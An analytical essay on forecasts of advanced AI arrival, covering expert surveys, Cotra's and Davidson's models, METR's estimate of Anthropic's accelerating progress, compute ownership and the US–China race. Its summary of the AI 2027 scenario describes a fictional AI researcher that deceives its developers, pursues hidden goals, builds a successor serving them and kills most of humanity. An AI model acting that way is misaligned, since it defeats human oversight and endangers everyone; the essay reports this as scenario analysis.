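For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The main question was when there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060, only one year different from the 2016 survey. The 13-year change that followed was probably due to the strong effect on researchers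 of the rapid progress around the launch of ChatGPT.

The wording of the questions had an even larger effect. Some participants gave the probability of success by certain years, and others gave the year by which certain probabilities would be reached. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17.

For the question about high-level machine intelligence, participants also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The date of 2047 therefore applies only if there is no large war or similar catastrophe, and an overall forecast should be somewhat later.

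Most participants did not expect a fast takeoff. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within 30 years. Davidson's estimate was much faster, at less than a year to superintelligence. Grace and colleagues caution that the researchers know the technology well but are not experts in forecasting. Participants were also divided about the outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

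### Which expectations held

Cotra was right that companies could keep improving AI by spending more on computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), her and Davidson's estimates of spending growth and the price of computing were also close.

Forecasters who expected slower growth did worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that this was already too low by the following year. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024. With their figures, Cotra's model gives a median arrival date for transformative AI of about 2090. Cotra's own figure of $1 billion by 2025 may have been too high for a single run. *Takeoff speeds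 update crunch time* includes an estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5. OpenAI, which developed it, spent $7 billion on computing in 2024.

Cotra's largest error was in estimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve a narrow test more easily than general ability. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the image test was a poor guide because it was easy by then, and algorithms improve faster on harder tasks at the frontier.

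Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the observed rate would multiply effective compute by about 140,000, compared with about 600 at the expected rate. With the observed growth and a higher estimate of what AI can already do, Davidson's model gives full automation by about 2030.

The anchors mattered much less. Removing all of them except a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticized the anchors and expected that a new approach to AI would make the calculation obsolete. No such approach has appeared, but he was right that 2050 was too late.

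In her 2022 update, published a few months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra also underestimated demand. She was surprised that language models had so few useful commercial applications, and took this as a small reason to expect transformative AI later.

Her model also did not cover the use of much more computing power when an AI answers a question, which greatly improved AI's performance on long tasks from 2024. Davidson's model partly allowed for this, since developers in it can use large amounts of computing power at that stage to automate work sooner. Because chips can make AI more capable after training as well as during it, a forecast based only on the largest training run leaves out part of what existing hardware can do.

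## Forecasts of the date and speed, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI systems were doing enough useful programming for forecasters to extrapolate from their performance, whereas Cotra had started from the human brain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this period, is a story that describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project. He and his co-authors drew on trends, earlier forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game. To make the story concrete, they had to choose a complete setting as well as a date.

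### The setting in *AI 2027*

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It trains its systems mainly to help with AI research, so each one speeds up work on the next. China has much less computing power but brings its best researchers and chips together in one national project. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and by autumn China is only about two months behind. The US government tightens the company's security and becomes closely involved in its decisions, but does not take it over.

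In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027. By September it has a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that the system is deceiving them and has goals of its own. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

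The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, largely because China is close behind. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system and brings in outside safety researchers, who help build AI whose reasoning people can follow. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies, which keeps it ahead of China during this work. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up in charge. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander calls the result a kind of technofeudalism, in which a few dozen technology executives and US officials hold most of the power.

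The 2013 race model helps explain why the committee might choose badly. In the model, when rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level rises and falls with the size of its lead. The theft reduces that lead, and pooling American computing power restores it.

But the two endings do not isolate the effect of slowing down. The slowdown works partly because, in that ending, a few months are enough to make the AI safe. If that took five years, the committee could make the same choice and still lose either its lead or control of the AI. The two endings also do not show how likely each outcome is. Kokotajlo and his colleagues finished the race ending first and then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

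### How the dates moved

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of later years. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median for a rapid takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

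At the start of 2026 their dates were later still. Most of these forecasts concern the automated coder, AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It is an earlier milestone than the superhuman AI researcher. The medians over the year were:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
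| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Events in 2025 gave some support to the longer dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mostly because the estimate of how much it was helping at the start had been too high. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

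In the story, 21 months pass between publication and the start of 2027, when the takeoff begins. At 65% of the story's pace, this period would last 32 months, so the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

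The April revision came mainly from METR's measurements of the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the time a person would need for the longest programming tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

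On a simple extrapolation, these two changes bring the forecast date forward by about two years. The 80% horizon reached about three hours in April 2026. Growing from there to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 11 doublings, or five years at the old rate. Growing to one working year takes a little over nine doublings, or about three years at the new rate. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates because it also accounts for AI speeding up the research.

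No one knows which time horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any would. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore switched to a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder arrives is then

T = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

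where *U* is the current uplift, *U\** is the uplift of an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for the current uplift, 20 for the automated coder and five months for the doubling time:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The three methods the forecasters now used gave similar dates, and they described their forecasts as only slightly earlier than before, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year. They still disagreed widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.

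### METR's measurement

In November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which changed these forecasts within a week. METR's staff had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

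The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The tests are also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

The estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible, and adding the latest of them raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

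A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR agrees that other causes probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

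METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. People at Anthropic still do essential work, but they seem to do it much faster.

In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the calculation of how much faster has three steps. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. When software normally accounts for half of progress, for example, it has to improve three times as fast:

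0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, progress grows with the square root of the work, so a threefold gain requires nine times as much work. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much work after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the multiple needed by now may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

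### From a faster pace to a forecast of 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The number is easy to reproduce. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

That is about five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. It also surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the version of their model that used Kokotajlo's assumptions, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. On November 10, they all forecast that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

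They reached this judgment from several methods, which give different dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
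| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's research taste, its skill in choosing which experiments to run, keeps improving at the recent rate. The last method, called filtering, starts with many runs of the AI Futures Project's full model, each with different assumptions, and discards those in which AI is not speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

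Filtering gives an earlier date for two reasons. In the runs that survive, AI tends to have better research taste already, typically equal to that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Each improvement in these runs also speeds up the next. Adding the requirement that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May makes the date later, because the runs that fit both numbers are those in which AI's contribution grows more slowly.

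Filtering the model's runs on a speed-up of at least 1.7 is a problem because the model put the probability of such a speed-up at only 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the true speed-up may be lower. If METR was ten times as likely to report these figures when the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as when it is smaller, the probability that it is at least 1.7 rises from 4% to only about 29%. If the 4% deserves little weight because the model was wrong, then so does the model's date of February 2027. The straight-line extrapolations are cruder, but they do not depend on unlikely runs of a model that has just failed a test, and they still mostly give dates in the second half of 2027.

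### Self-reports and redactions

Several of these methods use Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity. In the company's staff surveys, the reported uplift in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If Kokotajlo had used an uplift of 4 instead of 2 in August, the formula would have given 13 months instead of 21, and an automated coder in September 2027.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR's own study of programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because the programmers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part. Lifland and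 his colleagues reply that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much. That is reasonable if the bias is constant, but enthusiasm for AI inside the company may also have grown, which could have increased the bias.

The capabilities index does not rely on anyone's impression of their own speed, which is a good reason to give it more weight. The 80% attribution is weaker because METR calls it a guess and based it largely on material that Anthropic then removed from the public report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers of the public report cannot check this.

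Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

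If both inputs triple relative to their old trends, software improves three times as fast. If only labor tripled, it would improve 1.8 times as fast, so AI's direct contribution is about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half.

If AI's share is 45%, its contribution to the overall pace is 1.4 instead of 1.7. This would still be a large effect, and AI arguably helped make the extra experiments worthwhile. But the lower share matters for future progress, because a company can copy software without limit but not chips. Acceleration that relies on ever more experiments would slow down when the supply of chips did.

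### The case for later dates

Mowshowitz, who was less surprised by METR's findings than most, warned against overreacting to them. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Small errors in measuring how fast an exponential trend is accelerating can considerably change the later dates projected from it, so plans should not depend on everything happening in 2027.

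A more fundamental disagreement is about how AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the transformation to take decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Hospitals, for example, can safely learn what an AI system does wrong only by using it cautiously for some time. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

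Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence, as most people use the word, is a useful idea. They think people's power comes mainly from their tools and institutions, and that AI will add to this power. People would spend more and more of their work specifying what AI should do and checking it. On this view the main dangers are accidents, misuse and concentrated power, and governments can deal with them as they appear.

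The two positions conflict less about the economy than they seem to. Most of the takeoff in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, which can automate its own research without permission from hospitals or factory owners. METR's findings concern the speed of research inside AI companies. They count against a version of the slow view in which AI research is as hard to speed up as everything else, but they are little evidence of how quickly AI will change other work. The main disagreement is whether a company could go from automated research to superintelligence using mostly computers, or would first need years of experience in the outside world.

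If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the setting would be closer to the slow, decentralized world that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes in one of its AI scenarios. Many developers would have comparable systems, and no single decision like that of OpenBrain's committee would settle the outcome. A slow spread would give regulators time to learn from small failures. But more people would have access to dangerous capabilities, and there would be no single leader with which to negotiate a pause.

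### How well earlier forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

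Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

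Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion a year for the leading company in September, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. This small effect fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is much slower than invention. *AI 2027* would also predict a small effect at this stage, so it is weak evidence for one view over the other.

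Todd's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress will return to its slower pre-2024 pace, but it is weaker support for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Because the misses share this cause, a dozen of them are closer to one independent error than to twelve. The forecasts also concerned tests and sales, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose good research directions, and there is no agreed test of that skill.

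### What a 2027 arrival would settle

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, much of the setting is already known. It would run on chips that factories have made or could make by then, enough to run the tens to hundreds of millions of current-quality agents that Li and Bye estimated. One of today's leading companies would almost certainly build it, because a newcomer would not have time to raise the money and get the hardware. Safety methods would be similar to today's, and Lifland and his colleagues do not think companies are on track to make such a system safe with them. Advanced nanotechnology and human brain emulation would not arrive before it unless AI developed them very quickly.

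The value estimate would depend almost entirely on the transition risk, and little on the background hazard. At the rates used earlier, a year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and a 2.5% risk of death for an average person.

A date in 2027 doesn't settle how long the takeoff will last, how far ahead the leading company will be, or whether it can keep its lead. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Lifland and his colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The US government might take control of the work, supervise it or stay out.

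Outsiders also do not know how much effort will go into safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures for how it allocates computing power, but halfway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capability and safety work. The forecast applies only if no one deliberately slows down, so it does not give a date for the case where companies or governments slow down in response to it.

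## Chips, companies and rival states, 2025 and 2026

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, one of the few companies with enough chips will build it, and nearly all of these companies are American. The gaps between them, and their lead over Chinese competitors, affect how careful the leader can be without being overtaken and how much power it would gain by succeeding.

### Who has the chips

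The usual unit for adding up different kinds of AI chips is the H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, largely because of chips it designs itself.

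OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from companies like these. The estimates for the end of 2025 are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for other things:

| Developer | Computing power in H100s | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rents from Google and Amazon |
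| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mostly its own data centers |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly Meta |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller developers.

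OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore still grow by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and both rates continue, their share after five years will be

20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%

After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

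The leading developers also do business with each other. Google competes with Anthropic and supplies many of its chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A company that earns money from a rival's growth has less to lose if the rival wins, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 race model.

### What the companies have agreed to spend

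Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centers and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

They have promised far more for later years. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg count, puts the future commitments of these four companies and Oracle at over $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. These totals include some things unrelated to AI, such as licenses for media content, and some of the contracts last for decades.

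Anthropic has taken on obligations of a similar size with much less income to pay for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. That year's payments are slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's September rate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, so about three-quarters appears to be firm.

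### What could interrupt the growth

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war or blockade there would cut off most of the new supply, which other countries could not quickly replace. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses construction times of two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories. The existing supply also has little slack, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

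AI chips can't be used without a building to house them and electricity to run them. OpenAI's data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and the company forecast more than 10 gigawatts for 2027. Sytsma gives a range of 15 months to five and a half years for building a data center. Delays are already affecting the largest companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

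Many communities do not want data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them, and the industry lost nearly all of these votes, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Developers can often build somewhere else, so local votes will probably delay projects and raise their cost more than they reduce how much gets built nationally.

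Money may be a more serious limit. Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies, now spend more cash than they take in, and Oracle does not expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028. In October and November 2026 an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise the money to pay for their contracts, which remain in force.

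All of these problems would affect the growth of computing power much more than the amount already running. Even a sharp fall in investment might therefore come too late to prevent transformative AI from arriving in 2027. If it takes until the 2030s, the same fall could delay it by years, unless better algorithms compensated for the slower growth in computing power.

### How much a developer's computing power matters

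Three researchers at MIT measured how much of the difference between AI models comes from the computing power used to train them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

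ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. The period term measures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning any lasting advantage in a company's methods, data or engineering. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model.

The estimate of *b* is 0.79, so ten times as much training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by *b* shows how much extra compute it is worth. Microsoft's developer term is 1.407, which gives

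10^(1.407 / 0.789) ≈ 61

Microsoft's models performed as well as small developers' models trained with about 61 times as much compute, compared with only 2.3 times as much for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

These differences matter less at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the data, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30%, and the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute, enough to explain the entire improvement. Progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to only 7.5 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to training compute.

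Efficiency has done much more to reduce the compute that older abilities require. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold in roughly two years. This partly overstates the saving. Nvidia made the small model at the end of that comparison, Minitron 4B, by shrinking a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

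The study also provides only weak evidence about the leading labs' proprietary techniques. OpenAI's developer term is equivalent to a tenfold advantage, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outsiders' estimates. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use much of their computing power after training, and the data end before the faster progress of late 2025. METR found that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so software may now matter more at the frontier than it did in the period studied.

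### How many developers can stay at the front

A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods will score about 72% on the test when the leader scores 85%. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap corresponds to a delay of about a year and a half. Methods ten times as efficient would close the gap, but only until the leader adopted them too.

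On these figures, all five labs in the table have enough computing power to stay within about a year and a half of the leader. A new company would need tens of billions of dollars to join them. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share of the world's chips, the number of labs that can keep up may fall to two or three.

In public rankings, models' ratings have instead moved closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th fell by 53%, and its lead over the 50th fell by 66%.

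More releases by the leading companies explain only part of this, because the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. At a gap of 100 points, voters prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

Developers tended to improve most where they were weakest. If a developer was 10 points further behind in one category, such as coding, its next release typically gained an extra 4.8 points there. But in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently better or worse than its overall strength would suggest.

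The MIT study and the LM Arena data are compatible. If the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, many developers can produce good answers to ordinary questions while only a few can afford to train the best model. LM Arena voters may also struggle to tell two good answers apart, even if one of the models is much better at research that takes a week. The rankings also exclude the strongest models, which the leading labs have not released.

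Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the crowding. In their model, developers can converge because diminishing returns let a developer that is behind gain more from its next investment than the leader does. AI that speeds up AI research could reverse this, because each improvement would help the leader make the next one. The recent convergence is therefore weak evidence that developers would stay close together during a takeoff.

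Until then, having many developers near the frontier with public scores resembles the public-information case of the 2013 race model, in which developers know each other's capabilities and a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut precautions.

### The lead over China and open models

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share has been falling. The five largest American owners together had about 14 times as much as the Chinese companies. At the recent rate of growth, the world's stock of chips would take almost two and a half years to grow 14-fold.

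The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and in December 2026 they are some months behind the strongest public American models. They are probably further behind the best unreleased models.

The two gaps can differ because a country's total stock of chips does not determine the size of its largest training run. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model while American companies divide theirs among many developers and millions of customers. It can also rent chips abroad and learn from models that others have built.

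The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, the controls should make it hard for Chinese developers to take the lead. They should do less to stop Chinese developers from matching American models some months later, when doing so takes less compute. With fewer chips, these developers can also run fewer copies of a finished model, which would matter a great deal if AI were doing most of the research.

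Smuggling weakens the controls and makes the Chinese total uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

Export controls cannot prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

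In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because a company that distills successfully will look like one with unusually efficient methods.

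Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the developer needs a stronger model to learn from. An American lab can limit distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it earns nothing from selling that model. If labs do this, the public will know less about how capable the best AI is.

Stealing a model would close the gap at once, but the thief would still need chips to run it. With a fourteenth of the computing power of the five American companies, Chinese companies could run about a fourteenth as many copies and would be at the same disadvantage in running experiments. A theft might therefore not keep the two countries level for long.

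In the 2013 model, export controls and better security could make the race safer by widening the lead, but only if there is a single leader. Controls on sales to China do not widen the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may use up the extra time racing each other. Controls could also make China more hostile to an American success, which would raise the enmity in the model and offset part of the benefit.

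### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

Countries usually catch up with whoever first develops a new technology. Sytsma models the conditions under which this might not happen with AI, and calls the result a decisive economic advantage. In that situation, the leader's advantages reinforce each other, so the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

The model has two competing blocs. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Without the effects of the initial lead and of hardware shortages, the gaps change at these rates:

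rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

The numbers λₓ and λ_z are negative if leads fade as rivals copy and invest. The number β measures how much wider use improves AI, for instance by providing data, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. Even if each lead would fade by itself, the two together grow when

βρ > λₓλ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both leads fade at 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another, the leads fade at 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is about 0.06, so the follower catches up.

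A leader can also widen its lead by spending its higher income on more hardware than the follower can match. Or λₓ may be positive, which means that a lead in AI quality grows on its own. This happens in an intelligence explosion, where better AI speeds up the leader's own research.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gap between leader and follower tended to close in about a fifth of them, while in about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer initial lead made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

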